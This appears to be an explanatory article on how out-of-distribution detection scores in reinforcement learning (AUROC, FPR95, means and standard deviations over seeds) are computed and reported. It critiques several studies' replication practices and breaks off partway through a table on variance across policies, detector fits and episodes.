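# Out-of-distribution detection scores in reinforcement learning: variation between random seeds, numbers of trials, and how to read mean and standard deviation

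## What does a detection score measure, and what counts as a trial?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing when the agent meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. A trained agent keeps acting even when its training no longer applies, but a timely warning lets an operator stop it or switch to a safer controller. Researchers usually give a detector a score between 0 and 1, repeat the experiment a few times, and report the mean and standard deviation. The meaning of those two figures depends on how the researchers computed the score and which part of the experiment they repeated, both of which vary between studies.

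### Policies, episodes and OOD conditions

A policy is the trained rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In cartpole, a small standard test problem, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. At each timestep, the policy receives an observation (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and chooses a push, and the simulator computes the next state. A transition is one such step from a state, through an action, to the next state. An episode is a sequence of transitions from a starting position until the pole falls or the time runs out.

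Every push affects all later observations, so what counts as "normal" data depends on the policy. Two policies may both balance the pole well, one with small corrections near the centre of the track and the other with wide swings. A detector fitted to the first policy's episodes might flag the second policy's as anomalous.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) defines an OOD condition as one where any component of the loop between agent and environment departs from the training set-up. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) divides these conditions into sensory anomalies, which change only what the agent observes, and semantic anomalies, which change how the environment works. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution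 Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) uses both kinds, adding random noise to every pixel of the images in the video game Pong and changing gravity in CartPole from its default of 9.8 to values between 0.98 and 98. Some earlier authors used the term OOD only for changed dynamics, but the wider definition covers both kinds.

A case counts as OOD because the experimenter intervened, whatever the case looks like. If gravity doubles halfway through an episode, every later timestep counts as OOD, including the first one or two, when the pole's motion has barely changed. Some interventions are even harder to see. If an injected fault delays the observations by a few steps, each delayed observation is still ordinary, so a detector that looks at observations one at a time has no evidence of the fault. A low score can therefore reflect a poor detector or a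 faint anomaly.

### One detector from start to finish

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each observation, transition or episode by how much it differs from the training conditions. Here, a higher score means a greater difference. One simple kind of detector learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the size of its prediction error as the score.

1. Train a policy at gravity 9.8 until it balances the pole reliably, then freeze it.
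2. Run the frozen policy through a set of normal episodes and fit the prediction model to them. Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on 30 episodes per policy; *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on detecting changed dynamics, uses 45.
3. Run the same policy through fresh episodes, some normal and some with gravity at 19.6.
4. Score every transition. Under doubled gravity the pole tips faster than the model predicts, so the errors should grow.
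5. Compare the scores from the altered episodes with those from the normal ones and reduce the comparison to a single figure, usually the AUROC.

The detector meets no altered episodes before step 3, which mimics deployment, where nobody knows in advance what will go wrong.

Steps 1 and 2 can also merge, so that training a new policy also produces a new detector. This happens with the detectors that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro test, which compute their scores from the policy's own neural network. In an ensemble, the researchers train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and measure how far the copies disagree about the value of an action. In Monte Carlo dropout, they feed one network the same observation several times, switch off a different random selection of its units each time, and measure the spread of the outputs.

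### AUROC by counting pairs

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD cases caught against the share of normal cases wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD case scores higher than a randomly drawn normal case. Some papers call it AUC.

Suppose three normal cases score 1, 3 and 6, and three OOD cases score 4, 5 and 9. There are nine pairs of one OOD and one normal case, and we count those in which the OOD case scores higher.

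| | Normal: 1 | Normal: 3 | Normal: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD: 4 | higher | higher | lower |
| OOD: 5 | higher | higher | lower |
| OOD: 9 | higher | higher | higher |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that scores cases at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and one that scores every OOD case above every normal case gets 1.

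AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the 9 to 900 would leave it at 0.78, while raising the 5 to 7 would increase it to 8/9, or 0.89. AUROC also doesn't involve an alarm threshold, so a good value does not guarantee a usable alarm.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank cases the wrong way round. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, reasoning that unusually low scores can also indicate an anomaly. This is defensible, but it can inflate the mean if researchers apply it to each trial separately. A useless detector with AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.54 in two trials would be reported as 0.54 in both, giving a mean of 0.54 instead of 0.5.

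### FPR95 and the tail

FPR95 is the share of normal cases that a detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD cases. Lower is better, and an uninformative detector scores near 0.95. The threshold depends on the lowest OOD scores. With 20 OOD cases, catching 95% means catching 19, so the threshold is the second-lowest OOD score. With 100 cases, it is the sixth-lowest.

In an extreme, invented example, there are 20 normal and 20 OOD cases. Nineteen of the OOD scores are above every normal score, and one is below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, and the FPR95 is 0 because the threshold only has to catch 19 of the 20 OOD cases. If a second OOD score falls below all the normal ones, the AUROC drops only to 0.90, but the FPR95 rises from 0 to 1, because catching 19 OOD cases now requires a threshold so low that it also flags every normal case. Real scores overlap more smoothly,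 but FPR95 still depends on a few tail cases, which makes it less stable than AUROC when there are few test cases.

The FPR95 threshold is calculated from the OOD scores, which an operator would not have. For their actual alarms, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores on separate normal episodes.

### Which cases go into the comparison?

In many experiments, a single episode contains both normal and anomalous transitions. Nasvytis and colleagues start the anomaly at a random moment and continue it until the episode ends, so transitions before that moment count as normal and later ones as anomalous. With many such episodes, a researcher can pool all the timesteps and compute one AUROC, or compute an AUROC for each episode and average them. These are different quantities. In the following invented example, the detector's scores are ten points higher throughout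 episode B, perhaps because the cart started in an awkward position.

| | Normal steps | OOD steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| Episode B | 11, 12 | 13, 14 | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | 1, 2, 11, 12 | 3, 4, 13, 14 | 12/16 = 0.75 |

The mean of the per-episode values is perfect, but the pooled value is mediocre. Pooling can also raise the value. For example, episode A might have normal scores of 1 and 3 and one OOD score of 2, while episode B has one normal score of 12 and OOD scores of 11 and 13. Each episode alone gives 0.5, which is chance level, but pooling gives 6/9, or 0.67, because the episode with the higher scores also has more OOD steps. Random onset times can easily produce that pattern.

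Pooled AUROC is closer to measuring how well a single fixed threshold would work across all episodes. Per-episode AUROC measures whether scores rise within an episode, regardless of their starting level. Nasvytis and colleagues compute AUROC on per-transition scores but don't say whether they pool the episodes first. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors in reinforcement learning, compute it for each episode and then average the results.

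The choice of normal cases matters too. Many detectors' scores rise during an entirely normal episode because late phases are harder to predict, so a comparison of late anomalous steps with early normal steps counts this rise as detection. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of completely normal episodes as anomalous, eight of their fifteen detectors appeared to detect a fault. To avoid this problem, both of their papers use matched-time scoring, which compares, for example, step 300 of an altered episode with step 300 of an unaltered twin that started from the same seed.

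### Seeds, trials and levels of replication

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long, random-looking sequence. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, this sequence determines the network's starting weights, the exploratory actions during training, the starting position of each episode and any added noise. Rerunning the same program with the same seed should give the same score, so it adds no information. A new seed can change the score considerably because small early differences compound during training.

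A trial is one repetition of an experiment that produces one score. The term is ambiguous unless researchers state which of three possible stages the repetition started from.

| Level of replication | What starts afresh | What stays the same | What the spread of scores describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | Policy training and everything after it | Method and environment | Variation for someone who builds the whole system again |
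| New detector | Detector fitting | The policy | Variation from refitting a detector to one finished agent |
| New episodes | Test episodes | The policy and the detector | Variation from outing to outing of one finished system |

Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment from ten seeds, and did not drop or replace any for poor performance. For each policy, they fitted each learned detector with three seeds and each purely analytic detector, such as a distance from the average normal state, only once. They set aside 20 normal episodes per policy for testing.

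For their intervals and tests, however, they count each policy as one observation, because episodes and timesteps under one policy share that policy's behaviour and the detectors fitted to its data. If a policy swings the cart widely, it does so in all its episodes, and running a hundred more would not show how the detectors would have done with a calmer policy. Ten policies with 20 test episodes each give 200 episodes but only ten independent trials of the method, so counting 200 trials would make the result look far more certain than it is.

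A seed can control less of an experiment than a reader assumes. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one seed sets the environment, the policy's noise, the collection of normal episodes and the detector's starting weights, but the policy is a single saved file. A new seed would therefore give new episodes and a new detector for the same policy. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro publish five trials for each altered setting but do not state what each trial repeated. The five scores might come from five newly trained networks or from five batches of episodes run through one network.

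### Mean, standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Let n independent trials give the scores x₁ to xₙ.

- The mean is their sum divided by n, written x̄.
- The standard deviation (SD) is the spread of individual scores around the mean: SD = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)].
- The standard error is the uncertainty of the mean: SD / √n.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would cover the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For roughly bell-shaped scores it is x̄ ± t × SD / √n, where t depends on n. It is 2.78 for five trials and falls towards 1.96 as n grows.

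Five invented trials with AUROCs of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.80, an SD of 0.079 and a standard error of 0.035. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 by default, which gives an SD of 0.071 for the same scores.

A bootstrap can also give the interval. Mittag and colleagues redraw their policies at random, with repeats allowed, and recompute the mean. They do this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. They redraw whole policies rather than single episodes because the redrawn units, like those counted by n in the formulas above, must be independent trials at the level the claim is about.

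## What do studies of reinforcement-learning detectors report?

The appendix to Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark lists the AUROCs of all 195 trials, five for each of 39 combinations of a detector and an altered environment, so anyone can recompute the means and standard deviations. Four later studies, published between 2024 and 2026, cover other detectors and subtler anomalies, but none report individual trial scores, and three give no measure of spread.

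### The 2021 benchmark

The benchmark has three environments. Cartpole is the pole-balancing task described earlier. In pendulum, the agent applies a turning force to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle based on the screen image.

The researchers chose a learning algorithm to suit the type of action in each environment. Cartpole and Pong offer a short list of actions, so they trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The pendulum's turning force can take any value within a range, so they used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one network chooses the force and a second estimates its value. AUROCs were higher with DQN than with DDPG, but the researchers never ran both algorithms on the same environment, so the difference could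 just as well come from the pendulum task. They call for more experiments on this point.

They tested the MC Dropout and ensemble methods described earlier, as well as MC DropConnect, which works like MC Dropout but switches off random connections between units instead of the units themselves. They report results for all three on cartpole and pendulum, but only for MC DropConnect and the ensemble on Pong.

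The researchers created 150 altered environments. For cartpole, they changed five physical quantities (gravity, cart mass, pole mass, pole length and the force of a push) to 18 values each, from a tenth of the default to ten times the default, which gave 90 environments. The other 60 were 40 altered pendulums and 20 kinds of corrupted Pong image. They then ran the trained agents in these environments and tested the detectors in the ones where the agents failed, but they did not define failure.

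Because of this selection, the 2021 scores measure how well the detectors notice changes that break the policy, and they may not carry over to changes the policy can handle. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) points out that an unfamiliar situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and that standard evaluations can mislead depending on which situations count as unknown.

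The selection may also explain why the detectors in the cartpole results were mostly given different tests. A network trained with dropout differs from one trained with DropConnect, so the two could fail under different conditions. The next table gives each changed value with the mean AUROC and SD over five trials.

| Changed quantity (default) | MC Dropout | MC DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
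| Force (10) | 2.5: 0.712 ± 0.049 | 1: 0.791 ± 0.127 | – |
| Gravity (9.8) | 49: 0.685 ± 0.069 | 78.4: 0.824 ± 0.112 | 98: 0.772 ± 0.045 |
| Cart mass (1) | 3: 0.701 ± 0.013 | 9: 0.781 ± 0.074 | – |
| Pole length (0.5) | – | 2: 0.880 ± 0.089 | 2: 0.883 ± 0.064 |

DropConnect was tested with a cart nine times the normal mass and Dropout with one only three times the normal mass, so DropConnect's apparent large advantage in detecting a heavier cart doesn't come from a direct comparison. The only direct comparison is between DropConnect and the ensemble, at pole length 2. Dropout shares no cartpole setting with either.

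The pendulum results are slightly easier to compare because Dropout and DropConnect were tested in the same three settings. Dropout has the higher mean in two and DropConnect in one. The ensemble was again tested on different changes. None of the detectors did well, with all eight pendulum means between 0.573 and 0.684.

### Individual scores

The table below shows the five scores used in the pole-length comparison, DropConnect's most variable cartpole setting, and three of the eleven Pong settings. For motion blur, the two numbers set the size and strength of the blur. For Gaussian noise, the number is the standard deviation of the random amount added to each pixel. A pixelation factor of 0.4 means the image was shrunk to 40% of its width and height, then enlarged again.

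| Setting | Detector | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole length 2 | DropConnect | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.822 | 0.936 | 0.765 | 0.880 | 0.089 |
| Cartpole, pole length 2 | Ensemble | 0.862 | 0.826 | 0.993 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.064 |
| Cartpole, force 1.0 | DropConnect | 0.748 | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.612 | 0.791 | 0.127 |
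| Pong, motion blur (15, 8) | DropConnect | 0.707 | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.011 |
| Pong, motion blur (15, 8) | Ensemble | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.011 |
| Pong, Gaussian noise 0.38 | DropConnect | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.012 |
| Pong, Gaussian noise 0.38 | Ensemble | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.005 |
| Pong, pixelation 0.4 | DropConnect | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.584 | 0.579 | 0.589 | 0.012 |
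| Pong, pixelation 0.4 | Ensemble | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.000 |

The cartpole scores vary far more than the Pong scores. With a force of 1.0, DropConnect's scores range from 0.612, not far above chance, to 0.921. At pole length 2, four of the ensemble's five scores lie between 0.826 and 0.870, and the fifth is 0.993. In each Pong row, the highest and lowest scores differ by at most 0.028.

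Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro do not state whether trial 1 of one detector shares a seed or a set of episodes with trial 1 of another, so readers cannot treat the columns as matched pairs.

### Best scores in the main text, means in the appendix

The tables in the main text give only the highest of the five scores, in a column headed "Best AUC score". The heading is accurate but easy to misread as the best result across environments. At pole length 2, the tables list 0.993 for the ensemble and 0.987 for DropConnect, while the means of 0.883 and 0.880 are in the appendix.

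Reporting the maximum score instead of the mean raises every figure that varies between trials, and it can also change which setting looks easiest. The main text gives DropConnect's best cartpole result as 0.992, at gravity 78.4. Its other four scores at that gravity range from 0.693 to 0.844, and its mean score was higher at pole length 2. Dropout's headline pendulum score is 0.727, at gravity 50, but its mean there is 0.661, lower than its mean of 0.684 with a heavier pendulum.

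Some of the paper's conclusions do not match its appendix well. For example, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro write that the ensemble had the lowest SD on cartpole, followed by Dropout. In the appendix, the smallest cartpole SD is Dropout's 0.013, for a cart of mass 3. Dropout's average SD over its three settings (0.044) is also lower than the ensemble's over its two (0.055). Since the settings differ, neither ordering is strong evidence of which detector is more consistent.

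They also write that the ensemble beat DropConnect on every type of Pong corruption. This is true of the single highest score for each type, but DropConnect has the higher best score in four of the eleven individual settings, all with weak or moderate noise. It has the higher mean score in three. The ensemble's large advantages are in motion blur and the milder pixelation.

### What did the trials repeat?

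The researchers do not state the number of test episodes or what each trial repeated. In Pong, the ensemble scored 0.823 under pixelation in all five trials, and 0.634 in all five under stronger pixelation. Five newly trained ensembles are unlikely to agree to three decimal places at both levels, so the Pong trials probably did not retrain the ensemble each time.

Pixelation is also the only one of the four corruptions without a random element. The two kinds of noise alter pixels at random, and the blur has a random direction. DropConnect's pixelation scores do vary, because it randomly switches off different connections on each pass. The researchers may have trained one ensemble for Pong and scored the same game frames five times, which would explain the whole pattern. In that case, the ensemble's small SDs on Pong reflect only the randomness in the corruption and don't indicate what a newly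 trained ensemble would score. This explanation is a guess, since a copying error could also produce identical rows. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro take the constant score as evidence of reproducibility.

The cartpole scores don't show whether the spread comes from new networks, new episodes, or both, because each episode starts from a slightly different position.

### How later studies repeated their experiments

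Two other early studies supplied the tests and baselines that later researchers use. Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) added sensor faults and physics changes to standard environments. It also proposed a detector that predicts several future states from past ones and scores the error. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) proposed the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), a version of the prediction-error detector described earlier that uses several neural networks. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM tied with the earlier detector on Danesh and Fern's tests and did better on new tests with altered dynamics.

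The next two studies in the table are *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, by Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), and *DEEDEE*. "Not stated" means neither the main text nor any appendix gives the detail. "Not established" means the answer may well be in the original paper or in released files, but later descriptions leave it unclear.

| Study | Trained policies | Detector fits | Test episodes | Meaning of any ± | Raw scores |
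|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | SD over five undefined trials | All trial scores in the appendix |
| Danesh and Fern (2021) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| PEDM (2023) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | One described per environment and noise level; number of seeds not stated | Number not stated | Number not stated | No ± in the result tables | Code released; scores not established |
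| Prashant and colleagues | Number not stated | One ensemble of five models described per environment; repeats not stated | 2,000 per environment | No ± | None in the paper, and no link to code |
| *DEEDEE* | One described per environment and noise level; number of seeds not stated | Fitted on 45 episodes; repeats not stated | 100 | No ± | None in the paper; code promised |
| Mittag and colleagues, *OOD-RL-Bench* | One | One per detector | 20 per anomaly | SD over episodes, printed for one baseline table only | Result files released; scores for single episodes not established |

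### DEXTER and the comparisons built on it

Nasvytis and colleagues designed anomalies that are hard to see in any single step. They trained a policy in an environment with random noise that was independent from step to step. At a random moment in a test episode, they made the noise correlated over time without changing its strength, so that each value depended on the previous one or on the one before that. Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics from the last ten observations. It then measures how many random splits of the data are needed to separate that window from the rest, because unusual windows take fewer splits.

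DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 settings with correlated noise. Some gaps are wide, such as 0.89 against 0.51 for PEDM in the simplest environment, where the agent observes only the noise. Others are as small as 0.56 against 0.52. The researchers repeated the test with several onset times and starting states, but the result tables give only one figure for each setting, with no measure of spread. A reader therefore cannot judge whether a gap of 0.04 would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

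The researchers trained a separate policy for each noise level. In one robot-arm task, DEXTER scored 0.62 with light noise, 0.70 with medium noise and 0.67 with strong noise. If they trained only one policy per level, nobody can tell how much of the difference between these scores comes from the noise and how much from the policies.

*DEEDEE* presents a much simpler detector for the same tests. For each window, it keeps two statistics instead of DEXTER's 794, the average and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. On the tests with noisy observations, its average AUROC is about 0.05 higher than DEXTER's, though the two detectors' scores are sometimes only 0.01 apart, with either one ahead. The paper gives training times averaged over 15 runs, but a single AUROC for each setting.

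Its two tables on correlated noise contain 96 AUROCs for DEXTER, PEDM and two statistical change detectors, and all 96 match Nasvytis and colleagues' published figures to two decimal places. Either the researchers reran the released code with the same policies and seeds, or they copied the older results. If they copied them, the new detector and the other four may have been tested on different policies and episodes, and part of any gap between them would then be due to chance.

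According to the text, DEEDEE beat PEDM in all twelve settings with noisy observations, but in the table PEDM is ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. The seven wins over DEXTER claimed from the same table include a tie at 0.93. In a third table, two of DEXTER's scores for the robot-arm task differ from the 2024 values and match its scores for another task, which looks like a copying error. This changes the result, because DEEDEE scored 0.72 in both settings, far below the printed 0.85 and 0.88 but about level with the 2024 values of 0.71 and 0.73.

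### One AUROC from 2,000 episodes

Prashant and colleagues tested their detector, COTD, on far more episodes than the other studies used: 1,000 unaltered ones in each of four environments, 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions, and 500 with randomly chosen physical parameters. COTD uses five networks that learn to reconstruct the next state from the current one. A transition that they reconstruct badly is probably unfamiliar. The researchers also retested three detectors from earlier papers, DropConnect, PEDM and DEXTER.

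The scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the agent learned with a different algorithm and the parameter ranges include the training values. Cartpole's gravity could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50, so some "altered" episodes may have been almost normal. DropConnect scored 0.750 on cartpole with changed parameters, compared with means of 0.781 to 0.880 in the 2021 benchmark, but this difference cannot be attributed to chance or to any one change in the design.

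COTD has the highest "overall" score in every environment, but this score covers different tests for different detectors. COTD's is the average of its scores on changed environments and on rarely visited states in the normal environment. PEDM and DEXTER have no score for rare states, so their overall scores cover only changed environments. On changed environments alone, COTD still leads both detectors in all four environments, but by less. On the pendulum, it scores 0.733 to PEDM's 0.706, which the researchers report as a 4% improvement. For disturbed actions, DEXTER has the higher AUROC in three of the four environments. None of these figures has an error bar, and the researchers do not state how many agents they trained.

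### *OOD-RL-Bench*: one policy, twenty episodes

Mittag and colleagues describe their replication more fully than the other studies do. They trained one policy for LunarLander, in which the agent fires engines to land a small spacecraft. They fitted each of eight detectors once, on 30 normal episodes, and then ran 20 episodes for each of nine anomalies. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166. They used one base seed for the whole run.

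They simulated noisy, missing or delayed sensor readings by altering a recording of a normal episode, so every detector scored the same flight. A stuck engine or changed physics affects where the spacecraft goes next, so they applied those faults during the flight and compared it with a normal flight from the same seed.

The table gives averages over the nine anomalies. The delay is the number of steps between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm, out of a maximum of 334.

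| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics in a recent window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the state | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between predictions | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
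| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal state | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM has the best AUROC but takes the longest to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold is the highest score among the normal transitions held back for calibration. As a result, many anomalous scores that are higher than their normal counterparts are still too low to trigger an alarm. The time-series detector has an AUROC almost as high and raises its first alarm more than 200 steps sooner.

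The averages also depend on which faults the researchers chose and how strong they made them. The time-series detector was best on three sensor faults, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The best AUROC from any detector was 0.697 on delayed observations and 0.636 on a fault that distorts movement only when the main engine fires. A benchmark with more delays and fewer noisy sensors could rank the detectors differently. When the researchers strengthened one change in the physics from 0.1 to 0.8 on their scale, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927.

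Mittag and colleagues computed their SDs and bootstrap intervals over episodes. They recommend stating the confidence-interval method for every metric, but their paper gives intervals only for a check of the kind described earlier, in which the later part of normal episodes is labelled as anomalous. In that check, the Lyapunov detector scored 0.812 and CUSUM scored 0.637 (SD 0.257, 95% interval 0.528 to 0.738). With matched-time scoring, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC on real anomalies falls from 0.901 to 0.539.

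The CUSUM interval shows how imprecise an average over 20 episodes can be, but it applies only to new flights by the same policy with the same fitted detector. PEDM's 0.035 lead over the time-series detector has no printed interval, even for variation between episodes.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They present the rankings as a demonstration of the framework in one environment with one policy, and they note that the engine and physics faults would need new code in other environments. They released the policy, code and result files, so others can train more policies and check whether the detectors still rank in the same order.

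## Why do scores change from run to run, and by how much?

A new seed changes every random choice a program makes, from the initial network weights to the test episodes, and any of those choices can change the detection score. Researchers have measured the effect mostly in image classification. In two such studies, which used the same type of detector and the same two datasets, the SD of AUROC across retrained networks was 0.003 and 0.149. Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because a new policy visits different states, which changes both the detector's training data and its test data.

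### From the first weight to the last episode

Training begins with random network weights, which in a deep Q-network determine the first value estimates and therefore the first actions. The program usually replaces some of those actions with random ones so that the agent learns what the alternatives do. It stores the resulting transitions in a memory and updates the network on small random batches from this memory, a step called replay sampling.

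Each random choice affects the later ones. Suppose two runs are identical until one exploratory push, and the pole then falls at step 60 in the first run and step 200 in the second. The second run has 140 more transitions in its memory, so its next batches, weights and actions will differ from the first run's. An image classifier also starts from random weights and learns from random batches, but every run trains on the same images.

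The normal episodes used to fit the detector start from random positions, so a second set of 30 would differ from the first. A neural network detector adds further variation through its random initial weights and batches. A detector that measures the distance from the average normal state has neither, so fitting it again to the same 30 episodes always gives the same result, but 30 new episodes would shift the average.

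Testing adds random starting positions, sensor noise and, in some studies, a random start time for the anomaly. In a 200-step episode, an anomaly that starts at step 20 leaves 180 anomalous steps to score, while one that starts at step 190 leaves only ten. Those ten all come from one brief stretch of movement, so the AUROC for that episode could easily be very high or very low. *OOD-RL-Bench* avoids this variation by starting every anomaly at the same step, but its scores therefore describe only anomalies that start at that step.

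Two runs with the same seed can still give different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order depends on which part of the calculation finishes first. The difference is tiny, but it can change which action the agent takes when a deep Q-network's estimates for two actions are almost equal. From that step on, the two runs collect different data. Researchers can check for this by running the same seed twice. Many software libraries also have a deterministic mode, which is usually slower.

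### The policy selects the data

An invented example shows how much the policy alone can matter. Two policies balance the pole equally well and earn the same reward, but the first keeps the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre of the track, while the second lets it drift up to 1 metre either way. For simplicity, all positions within each range are equally likely. The detector's score is the reported position's distance from the centre, and the fault is a sensor error that adds 0.5 metres to every reading in a recorded episode.

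| | Steady policy | Drifting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal readings (metres) | −0.2 to 0.2 | −1 to 1 |
| Readings with the fault (metres) | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.56 |

With the steady policy, every faulty reading is further from the centre than every normal one, so detection is perfect. With the drifting policy, most faulty readings match positions that the cart often reaches anyway, so the detector does little better than chance. The method and the fault are the same in both cases, and the difference does not show in the rewards.

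In a live test, the policy would also respond to the false readings. One policy might steer the cart off the end of the track within a few steps, while another might settle half a metre from the centre and carry on. The two tests would then differ in how many anomalous steps they contain and what happens during them. In the 2021 benchmark, a new policy might also change the list of tests, because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only the altered environments in which their agents failed.

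### Ten runs of one algorithm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of seed effects in reinforcement learning, although it measured reward rather than detection. The researchers trained ten policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. All ten runs had the same settings and differed only in the seed. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward during training. The two curves were so far apart that they looked like results from two different algorithms.

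The caption gives t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Here t is the difference between the two group means divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. These two numbers cannot both come from one ordinary t-test. With five runs in each group, t = −9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002, or at most 0.0008 if the test allows unequal variances.

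The caption describes an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". The researchers do not explain the calculation, but they probably ran a test at many points along the curves and averaged the results. An average of p-values is not a p-value. The points are also not independent evidence, because the same ten networks produce all of them and a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead shortly afterwards.

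The p-value also calls for caution because all ten runs came from the same program with the same settings, so there was no real difference to find. If the split was random, as the supplement indicates, a valid test would give a p of 0.0016 or less only about once in 625 attempts. Even a deliberately unfair split would usually give a smaller t than the one reported. If someone ranked ten typical scores from a bell-shaped distribution and put the best five in one group and the worst five in the other, t would be only about 4. Either the HalfCheetah runs fell into two distinct clusters or the averaging produced a misleading figure.

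The experiment shows that two averages over five runs can look very different when only the seeds change, but it cannot show how often such averages mislead. The supplement has similar plots for a second algorithm, DDPG.

How much scores vary between runs depends on the algorithm and the task. In five runs of each algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Henderson and colleagues found a mean reward of 2,965 for TRPO, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 2,854 to 3,076. For DDPG, the mean was 1,632 and the interval was 607 to 2,370.

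The DDPG result also suggests how a seed could affect a detector. Hopper's episodes end early if the robot falls, and each step it survives earns a bonus. A policy can collect roughly 1,000 points just by staying upright for all 1,000 steps, and the researchers report that DDPG learned to do this. A detector fitted to such a policy would be trained on data from a robot that barely moves, and might flag ordinary hopping as an anomaly. A policy that hops would give the detector much more varied normal data. If some seeds lead to hopping and others to standing still, the detection scores could differ greatly between them.

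Some differences between published results come from the code rather than the seeds. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size in three public versions of the code. The mean rewards over five seeds were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. Running more seeds on one version would not have revealed the gap between versions. The same problem can arise when researchers rewrite an older detector to compare it with their own.

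### Splitting the variance into levels

A simple model shows how variation at each level of replication affects the mean. It treats the score from one test episode as the sum of four parts: the overall mean, a deviation due to the policy, a deviation due to the detector fit, and a deviation due to the episode. The SDs of the three deviations are σP, σD and σE. If researchers train nP policies, fit nD detectors to each policy and run nE episodes for each fit, then

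variance of the mean = σP²/nP + σD²/(nP·nD) + σE²/(nP·nD·nE).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Each term is divided by the number of independent draws at its level, so running more episodes reduces only the last term.

Suppose σP = 0.08, σD = 0.03 and σE = 0.12, values invented for illustration. Each design below uses 100 test episodes.

| Policies | Fits per policy | Episodes per fit | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
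|---|---|---|---|---|
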